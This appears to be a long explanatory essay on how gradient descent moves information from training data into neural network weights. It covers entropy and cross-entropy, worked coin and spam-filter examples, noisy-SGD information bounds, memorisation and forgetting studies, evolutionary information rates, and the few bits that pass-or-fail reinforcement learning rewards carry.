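# Gradient descent as a transfer of information from training data into model weights

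## Entropy, code length and the path from data to weights

Gradient descent is used to train almost every modern neural network. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which usually start out random. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the network's outputs fit a set of examples, such as labelled photographs or text in which the network has to predict each next word. When training ends, the engineers keep the weights and set the examples aside. Apart from what its designers built in, anything the finished network retains from the examples must therefore be stored in the weights.

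That observation suggests describing training using information theory, the mathematics of messages that Claude Shannon founded in 1948. In these terms, training transfers information from the training distribution, which produces the examples, into the weights. A finite sample carries some of the information about the distribution, and a long series of gradient steps moves some of that into the weights. Each stage can lose information about the distribution, and neither can add any. Some of the information that reaches the weights reflects only which examples happened to be drawn.

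Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019), in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, wrote that whatever a network "has gleaned from training data is encoded in its weights". They added that measuring this information is delicate, since a trained network is a fixed function and the standard measures can be infinite for it. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list this view among several routes to a theory, and summarise it as the idea that learning "is a process of extracting information from datasets" and compressing it into parameters or internal representations. They think a picture of this kind will probably hold, but that it does not yet explain how a particular architecture and training process carry out the compression, or what makes it succeed or fail. This gap is real, although their judgement is not quite neutral,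 since they make much the same criticism of the statistical view of learning and it supports their own programme, a "mechanics" of training.

### Gradient descent

The loss is a single number that measures how badly a network's predictions fit the sample. For each weight one can calculate how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. The list of all these slopes is the gradient. One step of gradient descent moves every weight a small distance against its slope:

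new weight = old weight − η × slope

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Then one calculates the slopes again at the new position and takes another step. Calculating them over the whole sample is expensive, so in practice each step uses a small random batch of examples, which gives a noisy estimate of the full gradient. This variant is stochastic gradient descent.

Simon and colleagues point out that an experimenter can record every weight, gradient and loss value during training, but that the complexity of the process makes it hard to understand.

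### Bits, codes and loss

A town's weather can illustrate all the measures. Each day is sunny with probability 1/2, cloudy with probability 1/4 and rainy with probability 1/4, regardless of the weather the day before.

The surprisal of an outcome with probability p is log2(1/p) bits. If sun has probability 1/2 and cloud and rain have 1/4 each, a sunny day has a surprisal of 1 bit and a cloudy or rainy day 2 bits. Surprisal can also be the length of a codeword. A clerk who telegraphs the weather each day could send 0 for sun, 10 for cloud and 11 for rain, and the length of each codeword in bits would equal the surprisal of its outcome.

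Entropy, written H, is the average surprisal under the true probabilities: 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 2 = 1.5 bits a day. No code that the receiver can split into messages as it arrives has a shorter average. In general the best such code takes at least the entropy and at most one bit more, a standard theorem that Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning*, make the starting point of their account. (They count in nats, which use natural logarithms; one nat is about 1.44 bits.)

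Suppose the clerk misjudges the climate and builds a code for a town with rain half the time and sun and cloud a quarter of the time each. Rain gets 1 bit, and sun and cloud get 2 bits each. Recording the real weather then takes an average of 1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 1 = 1.75 bits a day. This is the cross-entropy, the average surprisal of the data under the model's predictions, and it is the loss that engineers use to train language models and most classifiers. Cross-entropy loss is quite literally a code length, because a compression method called arithmetic coding can turn any model's probabilities into codewords whose total length over a long text is very close to the summed surprisal. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) use this in *How much do language models memorize?* to estimate compressed lengths from a model's probabilities without running the compressor.

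The clerk's mistake adds 1.75 − 1.5 = 0.25 bits a day. This difference is the KL divergence, the number of extra bits needed when using a code built for another distribution. It is zero only when the two distributions agree. A better model of the climate can remove the extra 0.25 bits, but no model can reduce the remaining 1.5, which is the entropy of the weather itself.

Mutual information, written I(X;Y), is the average number of bits of uncertainty about X that knowing Y removes. Suppose a neighbour reports only whether it was sunny. Half the time it was, and no uncertainty about the weather remains. The other half, one bit remains, because it could have been cloudy or rainy. The average uncertainty falls from 1.5 bits to 0.5, so the report carries 1 bit of information about the weather. Mutual information is symmetric, so knowing the weather also removes 1 bit of uncertainty about the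 report. Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y | Z), is the average number of bits of uncertainty about X that Y removes for someone who already knows Z. Someone who has looked out of the window already knows the weather, so the neighbour's report adds 0 bits.

If a child now relays the report and gets it backwards one time in ten, the relayed version carries about 0.53 bits about the weather, and no later retelling can raise that figure. This follows from the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing data cannot increase its mutual information with the source. The theorem does not account for computing time, and processing can make information usable to an observer who has too little time to extract it from the unprocessed data.

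### The chain and its two parts

Write P for the training distribution, S for the sample and W for the weights. They form a chain:

P → S → W

The training procedure has access to P only through S. It may also use random numbers, for the starting weights or the order of the batches, but those contain no information about P. By the data processing inequality, I(W;P), the information the weights contain about the distribution, therefore cannot exceed the information the sample contains about the distribution or the information the weights contain about the sample.

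One can say more than that. Mutual information obeys a chain rule, which allows the bits about P and S together to be counted in either order:

I(W; P and S) = I(W;S) + I(W;P | S) = I(W;P) + I(W;S | P)

Since W depends on P only through S, someone who already has the sample learns nothing further about the distribution from the weights, and I(W;P | S) is zero. What remains is the identity on which most of the subject turns:

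**I(W;S) = I(W;P) + I(W;S | P)**

The first part, information about the source that will produce new examples, is what one wants from training. The second is information about accidental features of the sample. To explain the second part, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, describe an observer who knows the distribution completely but has not seen the sample. Anything this observer can still learn about the sample by inspecting the trained model is specific to the data set, such as noise, irrelevant details or someone's phone number. Morris and colleagues call the same two parts generalisation and unintended memorisation, and measure the second in language models.

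The identity requires a prior over P, because I(W;P) is defined only when P is uncertain. This means fixing in advance a probability for every distribution that the data might have come from. Brown and colleagues include this prior as a "metadistribution" that generates the problem. A learner that knew P exactly could ignore the sample and write down the best model directly, and the second part would be zero. Choosing a prior is easy for a toy problem, but there is no agreed prior for "all English text", so in that case the split is more a way of thinking than a measurement.

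### A coin, a thousand flips and one weight

A coin-flipping example can be worked out in full. The coin's probability of heads is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the coin is flipped 1,000 times. The coin's bias corresponds to the distribution and the record of flips to the sample. The model has a single weight w and predicts heads with probability 1/(1 + e^−w).

For this model the slope of the log loss (in nats per flip) is the predicted probability minus the observed frequency of heads. Say 700 flips came up heads. Starting from w = 0, where the prediction is 0.5, the slope is 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2. With a learning rate of 1 the weight moves up to 0.2 and the prediction to 0.55. The next two steps bring it to 0.587 and 0.614, and after a couple of dozen it lies within a thousandth of 0.7. There the slope vanishes and training stops. Gradient descent settles on the observed frequency. (If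 every flip is heads, the weight keeps climbing and the prediction tends to 1.)

How much information is in the sample? A coin with a known bias has an entropy of somewhere between 0 and 1 bit per flip, and averaged over all biases this comes to 1/(2 ln 2), or 0.7213 bits. For 1,000 flips:

H(S | P) = 1,000 × 0.7213 = 721.3 bits

These bits are pure chance and remain uncertain even to someone who knows the coin's bias. The sample's full entropy is a little larger because the flips also contain some information about the bias, an amount the next step calculates.

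The trained weight depends on the flips only through the number of heads. With every bias equally likely, each count from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely too, so

I(W;S) = log2(1,001) = 9.97 bits

To split this figure, ask how uncertain the count remains for someone who knows the bias, b. The count then follows a bell-shaped distribution with variance 1,000 × b(1 − b), and the entropy of such a distribution is close to ½ log2(2πe × variance). The average of ln(b(1 − b)) over all biases is −2, which gives

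I(W;S | P) = ½ log2(2πe × 1,000) − 1/ln 2 = 7.03 − 1.44 = 5.59 bits

I(W;P) = 9.97 − 5.59 = 4.38 bits

The order of the flips gives no information about the coin's bias, so the whole sample also contains only 4.38 bits about it. The sample's entropy is therefore 721.3 + 4.4 = 725.7 bits.

| | 1,000 flips | 1,000,000 flips |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the sample, H(S) | 726 bits | 721,357 bits |
| Kept in the weight, I(W;S) | 9.97 bits | 19.93 bits |
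| of which about the coin, I(W;P) | 4.38 bits | 9.36 bits |
| of which about this run of flips, I(W;S given P) | 5.59 bits | 10.57 bits |

Training has discarded about 716 of the 726 bits, all of them about the order of the flips, and has lost nothing about the coin. But more than half of what it kept is due to chance. Suppose the coin's true bias is 0.7 and 713 heads came up. The weight settles at 0.713, and the extra 0.013 reflects only this particular sample. The error makes predictions slightly worse, by about 0.0006 bits per future flip, but gradient descent can't avoid it. On the sample itself, 0.713 has a lower loss than 0.7, by a similarly tiny margin, so a weight that started at the true value would drift away from it. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, derived a general form of this result. They split the cross-entropy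 loss on the training sample into four terms. The only term with a minus sign is the information in the weights about the training labels beyond what the distribution provides, so more of this information means a lower training loss.

The 4.38 bits also measure error. Jeon and Van Roy prove that when an ideal forecaster predicts each observation from the earlier ones, its total expected loss exceeds that of someone who knows the source by the information that the data give about the source. Over the 1,000 flips, the ideal forecaster's expected loss is 725.7 bits, compared with 721.3 for someone who knows the bias. The difference, 4.38 bits before rounding, is the extra error the forecaster makes while learning about the coin.

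All these figures depend on what was uncertain at the outset. If the coin is known to be fair, the trained weight still takes in about 6.0 bits, all of them accidental, since there was nothing to learn. If the bias is either 0.3 or 0.7 with equal odds, the weight can never hold more than 1 bit about the coin, however many times it is flipped. Achille and Soatto make the corresponding point about networks. The information needed to learn the distribution is bounded, provided the distribution's own entropy is finite, but the information needed to overfit, that is, to fit the accidents of the sample, grows in proportion to the number of examples. A network that learns random labels for pictures in ten classes has to take in log2(10), or about 3.3 bits, per picture, whereas the accidental information in the coin's single weight grows only with the logarithm of the number of flips.

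The coin example is simpler than real training because it used the whole sample at every step and ran until the slope vanished. If the weight had instead moved after each flip, with a fixed learning rate, its final value would also depend on the order of the flips. With unlimited precision, its trailing digits could then record far more than 10 bits about the sequence, and the extra information would not help prediction. Achille and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring how far a weight can be disturbed before the loss gets worse, and counting only the precision that matters. Even then, the mutual information between a real network's weights and its training data generally cannot be calculated. To examine it directly, they too use a model with one parameter, which learns the mean of 100 noisy numbers.

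### When the accidents cannot be left out

Brown and colleagues prove that for some tasks, any accurate learner must retain accidental information from its training data. In one of their tasks, the learner has to say which of many groups a new example belongs to. Each example is a string of d binary features, a few of which are fixed by its group while the rest are random. If the sample has as many examples as there are groups, about 37% of the examples will be the only one from their group. From a single example, a learner cannot tell which features define the group and which are random, so to recognise the group's next member it must keep most of the string, including the random features.

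Brown and colleagues prove that, for n examples, any learner close to the best achievable accuracy has an I(W;S | P) of at least a constant fraction of n × d, the length of the entire data set in bits. Someone who knew the groups could write down an equally good model in far fewer bits by listing each group's few fixed features. In a second task, a simplified version of predicting the next symbol in a text, an accurate learner must retain practically everything about a large subset of the examples. When they trained ordinary classifiers on synthetic data from the first task, an attacker who could only query the finished model recovered on average more than 97% of the bits of the one-of-a-kind examples.

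The proofs assume that the groups are unrelated, which is hardly true of language or images, though the authors expect weaker versions of the result to hold without this assumption. The proofs also depend on the amount of data. Once the sample grows to a modest multiple of N log N for N groups, almost certainly no group has only one example. An accurate model can then be much smaller, because it no longer has to store the random features along with the ones that matter.

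## How one gradient step carries information

Training changes the weights only through gradient steps. A spam filter with two weights can illustrate one such step. The filter represents each email with two numbers: x1, which is always 1, and x2, the number of times the word "prize" occurs. The label y is 1 for spam and 0 for ordinary mail. The filter computes a score a = w1 × x1 + w2 × x2 and estimates the probability that the email is spam as p = 1/(1 + e^−a). This is logistic regression, and the coin model above is the special case in which x1 is the only input.

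An email arrives with "prize" in it twice, and a person has marked it as spam. The loss is again the surprisal of the label in nats and, as with the coin, its slope with respect to the score is the prediction minus the outcome, p − y. This difference is the error signal. A small change in w1 shifts the score by x1 times as much, and a small change in w2 shifts it by x2 times as much, so

gradient = (p − y)x

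With a learning rate of 0.1, a step subtracts a tenth of the gradient from the weights. The table shows the same email run through three filters that differ in how well they predict it.

| Probability given to "spam" | Surprisal before | Error signal, p − y | Change in w1 and w2 | Surprisal after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0145 bits | −0.01 | +0.001, +0.002 | 0.0144 bits |
| 0.5 | 1 bit | −0.5 | +0.05, +0.10 | 0.83 bits |
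| 0.01 | 6.64 bits | −0.99 | +0.099, +0.198 | 5.94 bits |

The well-predicted email barely changes the weights because the error signal, which is nearly zero here, multiplies the whole gradient. It takes about 99 emails predicted at 0.99 to move the weights as far as one email predicted at 0.01. A weight also moves only if its input is nonzero. If the email had not contained "prize", x2 would have been 0 and w2 would not have changed.

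Gradient steps keep changing the weights even when the filter predicts the right probabilities. Suppose 70% of emails like this one are spam and the filter predicts exactly 0.7. Out of ten such emails, seven push the score up with an error of 0.3 and three push it down with an error of 0.7, so the pushes cancel. Each email still moves the weights, but its contribution carries information only about that email. As the model fits the distribution better, a larger share of each step comes from chance features of the sample.

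A deep network works the same way with more layers of multiplication. Its last layer turns a list of features z into one score per class and then into a list of probabilities ŷ. The error signal is ŷ − y, where y is now a list with a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. If the network gives three classes 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the second is correct, the error is 0.7, −0.8 and 0.1. Multiplying each error by each feature gives the gradient of the last layer. Backpropagation then passes the error down through the last layer's weights to get an error signal for the layer below, and so on to the first layer. The label enters this calculation once, at the top. As Harutyunyan, Reing and colleagues (2020) observe in *Improving Generalization by Controlling Label-Noise Information in Neural Network Weights*, the gradients of the lower layers therefore cannot contain more information about the label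 than the gradient of the last layer does. (A reward, which scores an answer without naming the correct one, produces a different error signal.)

### Why the bits are hard to count

Surprisal has no upper limit, but the error signal never exceeds 1 in size. A spam email predicted at 0.0001 has a surprisal of 13.3 bits, twice that of one predicted at 0.01, but moves the weights only 1% further. So we can't take surprisal directly as the amount of information transferred, which would be 1 bit for the email predicted at 0.5 and 6.64 bits for the one predicted at 0.01.

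Converting the size of a step into bits requires deciding how small a distance in the weights still counts. In the three-class example, the error is negative for the true class and positive for the other two, however confident the prediction was. Anyone who could read the error signal with unlimited precision could therefore recover the full label, even from a step too small to affect any prediction.

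Ordinary training involves no such decision. The sample and the random seed, the number from which a computer generates the starting weights and the order of the batches, determine the final weights exactly. If the data are real-valued measurements and the weights have unlimited precision, I(W;S) is typically infinite. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2018) state this for stochastic gradient descent in *Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms*. With text or coin flips, I(W;S) can't exceed the entropy of the sample, which was 726 bits for the thousand flips. The computer's number format also limits I(W;S), to at most 16 billion bits for a billion weights of 16 bits each. We can infer little from either limit about what the model learned.

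A freshly initialised network with a billion 16-bit weights fills a 2-gigabyte file, which a compression program can't shrink much because the weights are random. But the file contains no information about the training data, because training hasn't started. The random values come from the seed, so anyone with the seed and the program can regenerate the file.

The remedy is to condition on the seed R and measure I(W;S | R), the information the weights carry about the sample for someone who already knows the seed. This can differ greatly from I(W;S). For example, suppose a single weight starts at a random whole number from 0 to 255, and "training" adds one random data bit, with 255 wrapping round to 0. The trained weight is still uniformly random, so without the seed it carries 0 bits about the data. With the seed, subtracting the starting value recovers the bit. Because the seed is independent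 of the sample, knowing it can never lower the measured information. Even without the seed, a real network's weights reveal far more about the data than the weight in this example, because training pulls them towards values that fit the sample wherever they started.

### Adding noise to each step

A standard way to get a finite count is to blur every step. Pensia and colleagues analyse training in which the computer adds fresh random noise to each weight after each update:

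new weights = old weights − η × gradient + noise

Each step is then a noisy channel, like a radio link, with the gradient as the signal. The noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped) with standard deviation σ in each weight. Let d be the number of weights, T the number of steps, and L an upper limit on the length of any gradient (the square root of the sum of its squared slopes). The rule that picks the next batch must not depend on the current weights.

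The derivation first replaces the final weights with the path of weights from the first step to the last. The path includes the final weights, so it contains at least as much information about the sample. By the chain rule, the information in the path is at most the sum of the information each step adds, given the weights just before it.

For one step, the added information is the uncertainty about the new weights minus the part that is only noise. For continuous quantities the measure of uncertainty is differential entropy, which grows as the values spread out. It isn't a number of bits by itself, but the difference between two differential entropies is. The signal's squared length is at most η²L², and the noise's averages dσ². Signal and noise are independent, so the whole move has an average squared length of at most η²L² + dσ². Among all distributions with that average, the Gaussian has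 the largest entropy:

(d/2) log2(2πe(η²L² + dσ²)/d)

The entropy of the noise alone is (d/2) log2(2πeσ²). Subtracting it and adding up the steps gives the bound:

I(W;S) ≤ sum over T steps of (d/2) log2(1 + η²L²/(dσ²))

The learning rate and the noise level may change from step to step. The fraction inside the logarithm is a signal-to-noise ratio, and the formula has the same form as Shannon's formula for the capacity of a channel with Gaussian noise.

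The coin model has one weight, so d = 1, and the magnitude of its gradient p − y is at most 1, so L = 1. If the weight is updated after every flip with η = 0.1 and σ = 0.1, the ratio is 1 and each step transfers at most ½ log2(2) = 0.5 bits. Increasing σ to 1 lowers this limit to 0.007 bits, and decreasing it to 0.01 raises the limit to 3.3 bits.

Over a thousand flips, half a bit per step adds up to a bound of 500 bits. The final weight can hold a few bits at most. For a coin with a bias of 0.7, the added noise alone leaves the weight uncertain by about 0.5 either way, which corresponds to predictions from 0.59 to 0.79. The bound is loose because it counts all the information that entered the weight at any step, including what later noise erased. It also keeps growing with further passes over the same flips, and after 1,452 steps it exceeds the entropy of the sample.

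In a large network, the noise would have to be much larger than the gradient step. Setting σ = ηL gives a bound of about 0.72 bits per step for any large d, but this noise is added to every weight separately. In a network with a billion weights, its total length would be more than 30,000 times that of the longest permitted gradient step. Neu, Dziugaite and colleagues (2021) note in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent* that actually adding noise hurts performance in practice and leaves models underfitting their training data.

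Ordinary training adds no such noise, so σ is zero and the bound is infinite. Pensia and colleagues state that their result does not cover plain stochastic gradient descent. Choosing batches at random does not replace the noise, because it gives the step a finite number of possible values instead of spreading it over a continuous range. Pensia and colleagues also caution that a large I(W;S) does not prove overfitting.

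Neu and colleagues avoid this by adding the noise only in the analysis. The real weights follow their usual path, while the analysis tracks an imaginary path that uses the same gradients, calculated at the real weights, and adds Gaussian noise. The analysis bounds the information in the imaginary final weights and adds a penalty for how much the loss differs between the imaginary and real weights. More noise lowers the first part and raises the penalty. Two quantities measured along the path replace the fixed limit L. The first is how far each batch's gradient lies from the average gradient over the whole distribution, and the second is how much that average gradient changes when the weights shift slightly. The first comes close to measuring what the sample itself contributes, because someone who knew the distribution could calculate the average gradient without seeing the sample.

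The result concerns the gap between training and test error. Neu and colleagues acknowledge that it has odd features. For example, it improves with larger batches, although in practice these often lead to worse models. It also requires the noise levels to be fixed before training. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (Partohaghighi, 2026) lets them depend on the training path so far, for example on how variable recent gradients have been, but this generally adds a KL divergence term. All these methods measure a blurred copy of the model, so the number of bits depends partly on the analyst's choice of blur.

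### Keeping wrong labels out of the weights

Harutyunyan and colleagues used the step-by-step view to design a training method that limits how much information the weights hold about the training labels beyond what the inputs already show. This information is harmful when many labels are wrong, and Achille and Soatto had shown that storing it lowers the cross-entropy loss.

Harutyunyan and colleagues used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, as their test case, with 80% of the labels changed to a random wrong digit. Each label then contains about 3.26 bits that nobody could infer from the image. They prove that a classifier whose weights hold none of this information must, on average, get at least 80% of its training labels wrong. If the weights hold 1 bit per label, the minimum falls to 40.5%.

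The label information in the final weights cannot exceed the total in the gradients that produced them. The LIMIT method therefore controls the gradients by using a second network to predict, from each image without its label, the error signal that the classifier would receive. The classifier then trains on the predicted error instead of the real one. Without the label, the second network tends to predict the typical error for images of that kind, which for a mislabelled image usually pushes the classifier toward the correct class.

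The separation is imperfect because the second network learns from the real gradients, so it can memorise labels and pass them on. To counter this, Harutyunyan and colleagues penalise large predicted errors. If the predictions also include random noise, a bound of the same form as that of Pensia and colleagues applies. But the method worked about as well without the noise and trained faster, so Harutyunyan and colleagues left it out. The bound does not cover this noiseless version, so the support for it is experimental.

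| Training data | Standard cross-entropy | Best LIMIT variant |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 80% wrong labels | 87.2% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes), 40% wrong | 81.0% | 90.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), 40% wrong | 44.9% | 60.8% |
| Clothing1M (web images, roughly 40% wrong) | 68.9% | 71.4% |

The figures are accuracy on correctly labelled test images. Adding noise to the real gradients did not help on the MNIST task, where accuracy was 85.3% with Gaussian noise and 74.5% with another kind. So the gain came from which information the gradients left out, not from a general reduction in information. The advantage is smallest on Clothing1M, the only one of these sets with naturally occurring errors, where a rival method reached 71.2%, a difference well within the margin of error. The best results on the photographs and clothing also relied on initialising the second network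 from a standard classifier trained beforehand.

The gap between predicted and real gradients detected wrong labels well. Ranking images by this gap put a mislabelled image above a correctly labelled one more than 99% of the time in the easier cases and 91% of the time in the hardest.

Harutyunyan's later thesis, *On Information Captured by Neural Networks* (2023), moves from labels to whole examples. He defines an example's unique information by comparing the weights that training produces with and without it. In a task of distinguishing pets from deer, with fewer cats than dogs among the pets, cat images carried more unique information on average. He also notes that memorising wrong labels does little harm to test accuracy in some settings, but considerable harm in typical deep learning.

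### Repeated passes and overwriting

Most image classifiers are trained on each example many times. If the spam filter that started at 0.5 took three steps on the same email, the surprisal would fall from 1 bit to 0.83, 0.70 and 0.60. Each step adds less than the one before because the error signal shrinks. Extra passes can extract information about the sample that earlier steps missed, though they can't create any.

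Between one step on an example and the next step on it, steps on other examples can undo what the network learned. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (2018) counted how often networks misclassified examples they had previously classified correctly. On MNIST, 91.7% of the examples were never forgotten in any of five runs with different seeds. On CIFAR-10 the figure was 31.3%, and the forgotten examples tended to have unusual features.

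A model that estimates an average shows how later examples overwrite earlier ones. Its single weight moves a fraction η of the way towards each new number. With η = 0.01, an example's effect on the weight shrinks by 1% at every later step, to 37% of its original size after 100 steps and 0.004% after 1,000. If the numbers are independent and Gaussian, then once the weight has settled it contains 0.0145 bits about the latest number, 0.0019 bits about the one 100 steps earlier, and practically nothing about the one 1,000 steps earlier.

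But these figures apply only to an observer who doesn't know the other numbers, for whom the later examples act as noise. Someone who knew all the other numbers and the starting weight could subtract their effects and recover the missing number exactly, given enough precision.

In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) found both effects in practice. They planted 20 copies of each secret in a speech recogniser's training data, removed them after 50,000 steps and continued training. They measured exposure, the number of bits by which access to the model reduces the work of guessing a secret from a list of candidates. Exposure fell from 14.0 to 5.6 bits in the next 10,000 steps, which made the secrets about 330 times harder to guess, and to roughly 2 bits after another 40,000. In a language model, the secrets became no easier to guess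 than by chance within 10,000 steps.

Hard examples and examples with many copies faded more slowly. When the learning rate dropped to a tenth partway through training, examples seen just before the drop lasted much longer, because the later steps were too small to overwrite them. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) reports that during further training on new data, mislabelled examples disappear quickly while correct but atypical ones persist.

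Jagielski and colleagues gave an attacker the entire training set and the exact batch order for a small image classifier. The attacker reran the training with and without a given example and compared the results with the real model. Dozens of passes through the data after the example's last use, the attacker could still tell with 97% accuracy whether it had been used. For an attacker without this knowledge, the example became steadily harder to detect as training continued.

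The order of a model's training texts leaves faint traces that can be detected without rerunning the training. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared this order with the probabilities that language models give to the texts. Developers shuffle training texts at random, so the order is unrelated to the content. Yet the models gave slightly higher probabilities to texts that came later in training. The correlations were between 0.001 and 0.1. For Gaussian quantities, a correlation of 0.01 amounts to about 0.00007 bits of information per text. That is far too little to identify any single text, but the pattern was clear over hundreds of thousands of them.

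The order of the first pass remained detectable even after further training on the texts in a new order. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested the final version of OLMo, an open language model with 7 billion weights, which had trained on another 544 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) after its first pass. The chance that an unrelated model would show a correlation as strong as the one they found was less than one in ten billion. They also trained small models for up to ten passes, reshuffling the texts each time, and the final weights retained traces of the order of many earlier passes, though not all.

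## How many bits different kinds of feedback can deliver

A gradient step can't carry more new information about the world than the feedback used to compute it. That feedback may be the next token of a text, a label on a photograph, or a single pass or fail at the end of a long task, and the amount of information it contains differs between these by factors of thousands or more. Biologists studied the same limit decades earlier for an even cruder signal, whether an organism survives to reproduce.

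### Survival

In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, Kimura (1961) defined genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that it would occur by chance. By this measure, a gene variant that starts in one individual out of 1,024 and spreads to the whole population adds log2(1,024) = 10 bits.

Suppose each member of an asexual population has two offspring and half of all offspring die before reproducing. Even if only individuals without the variant die, the share of carriers can at most double per generation. The spread therefore takes at least ten generations, at one bit each. Without recombination (the mixing of two parents' genes in one child), whole genomes compete with each other, and this one bit has to cover all their genes together.

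Kimura's estimate was lower. He showed that the rate is proportional to the fitness a population loses while it replaces one variant with a better one. His value for this loss, 0.199 in natural-log units, corresponds to 0.29 bits per generation. At that rate, evolution would have accumulated roughly 100 million bits in the 500 million years since the Cambrian period began.

In a model David MacKay published in 1999, recombination greatly increases the information a population gains per generation. Worden (2022) describes the model in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* in order to argue against it. Each genome has G sites, each either good or bad, and an individual's fitness is its number of good sites. In every generation the population doubles and the fitter half survives. With 10,000 sites set at random, the average individual has 5,000 good ones, with a standard deviation of 50, and removing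 the less fit half raises the average by about 40. If the survivors copy themselves, the differences between them soon disappear and further gains depend on new mutations. MacKay found that the population then gains roughly one bit per generation. If the survivors recombine, their children combine good sites from different parents, which restores the spread, and the next round of selection raises the average by nearly as much again. The gain per generation is then of the order of √G bits.

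The deaths in a single generation can carry far more than one bit. There are about 2^1994 ways to choose 1,000 survivors from 2,000 offspring, so the choice could in principle contain about 1,994 bits. An asexual population loses nearly all of that information, because the descendants of a few genomes replace the rest. Recombination lets the results of many separate trials accumulate in one genome. Watkins, in *Precision of adaptation*, likewise finds a much higher channel capacity for sexual evolution, but only genetic codes that spread their information over many sites can use it.

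Worden argued in 1995 that the limit holds with or without sex. His bound is log2(N/2) bits per generation for N offspring per pair, which is 1 bit for four offspring and 3 bits for sixteen. He objects that MacKay never properly defines the information gained, and that fitness isn't a sum of separate contributions. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell fails if a single enzyme fails, however good the others are. The complaint about definitions seems weak, since a large population in MacKay's model gets nearly all 10,000 sites right within a few hundred generations, and one bit per generation would take thousands. The complaint about addition is much stronger. Worden concedes that his derivation isn't a rigorous proof, so the rate for real organisms remains unsettled.

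Yudkowsky (2007), in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, tried to derive a limit on genome size from the one-bit limit. Mammals miscopy about one DNA base in 100 million per generation, and he assumed that removing each harmful mutation takes one death. Selection could then protect at most about 100 million meaningful bases, or 25 megabytes at two bits per base. The results of a simulation he wrote to check this didn't match, and he added a warning to the post. According to a later summary on LessWrong, the argument probably failed because the individuals that die tend to have more harmful mutations than average, so one death can remove several. With random mating and perfect selection, halving the mutation rate would quadruple the information a genome can sustain.

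The number of sites that selection now protects doesn't measure how much information selection put there either. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) considers a model in which every site changes the effect of every other site. In this model, a random genome of 5 million bases stops evolving after about 17 beneficial mutations, because any further single change would lower fitness. Selection then protects all 5 million sites. Counting two bits per protected site would credit selection with 10 million bits, although almost the entire sequence is as random as it was at the start. It would be the same mistake to use file size to measure the information in the 2 gigabytes of untrained weights from the previous section.

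### A single pass or fail

*Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization* (Krakauer, 2011) points out that organisms can get around the slow channel from environment to genome by evolving the ability to learn. But some learning relies on feedback almost as sparse as survival. In reinforcement learning, a model tries something and receives a score. For example, a language model might write a solution to a maths problem, and a program then checks the final answer. A policy-gradient method, the usual kind for language models, then makes the tokens of successful attempts more probable and those of failed attempts less probable.

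If the model succeeds with probability p, a pass or fail carries on average

h(p) = p log2(1/p) + (1 − p) log2(1/(1 − p)) bits

Feedback that reports only success or failure delivers the most information on average, 1 bit per attempt, when the probability of success p is 0.5. The average falls to 0.47 bits at p = 0.1 and 0.08 bits at p = 0.01. A success at p = 0.01 is highly informative, but it happens on average only once in a hundred attempts.

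| Feedback | Most it can deliver |
|---|---|
| Survival of half the offspring, without recombination | 1 bit per generation for the whole population |
| Pass-or-fail reward | h(p) per attempt, never above 1 bit |
| Label from ten equally likely classes | 3.3 bits per example |
| Next token, from a vocabulary of 50,000 | about 16 bits for an untrained model, 1 to 3 bits later |

The range in the last row reflects two estimates. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), by Toby Ord of the University of Oxford, starts from 16 bits per token, lowers this to 11 for a model that knows how common each token is, and settles on about 3 for most of training. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, puts the loss on typical text at around 1 bit per token. Even at 1 bit per token, a thousand tokens of supervised text contain about 1,000 bits, while a thousand-token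 attempt graded pass or fail provides at most 1 bit.

The gap widens with longer tasks. Ord considered 10,000 tokens a reasonable length for one attempt at a hard reasoning problem, which gives less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. He guessed a million tokens for software tasks that take a person an hour or two. He concluded that reinforcement learning lowers the maximum information per unit of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

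Thinking Machines derived the ceiling from the form of the policy-gradient update:

update = direction × advantage

A policy gradient update for one attempt is a direction multiplied by a number called the advantage. The direction is the change in the weights that would make the attempt more probable, and anyone with the model can calculate it without knowing how the grader works. The advantage is the reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward for several attempts at the same problem. The update therefore depends on the grading only through the advantage. By the data processing inequality, the information the update adds about the reward function, given the training so far, is at most the entropy of the advantage. An advantage with B possible values can supply at most log2(B) bits, even if the update changes billions of weights. When every attempt at a problem fails, all the advantages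 are zero and those attempts don't change the weights. At a success rate of 1%, every attempt fails in 72% of groups of 32.

In one experiment, the company trained a model on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each. Each attempt was marked pass or fail, so the feedback contained at most about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. Someone with the original model, the problems and the random seed could in principle rebuild the trained model from the list of passes and fails.

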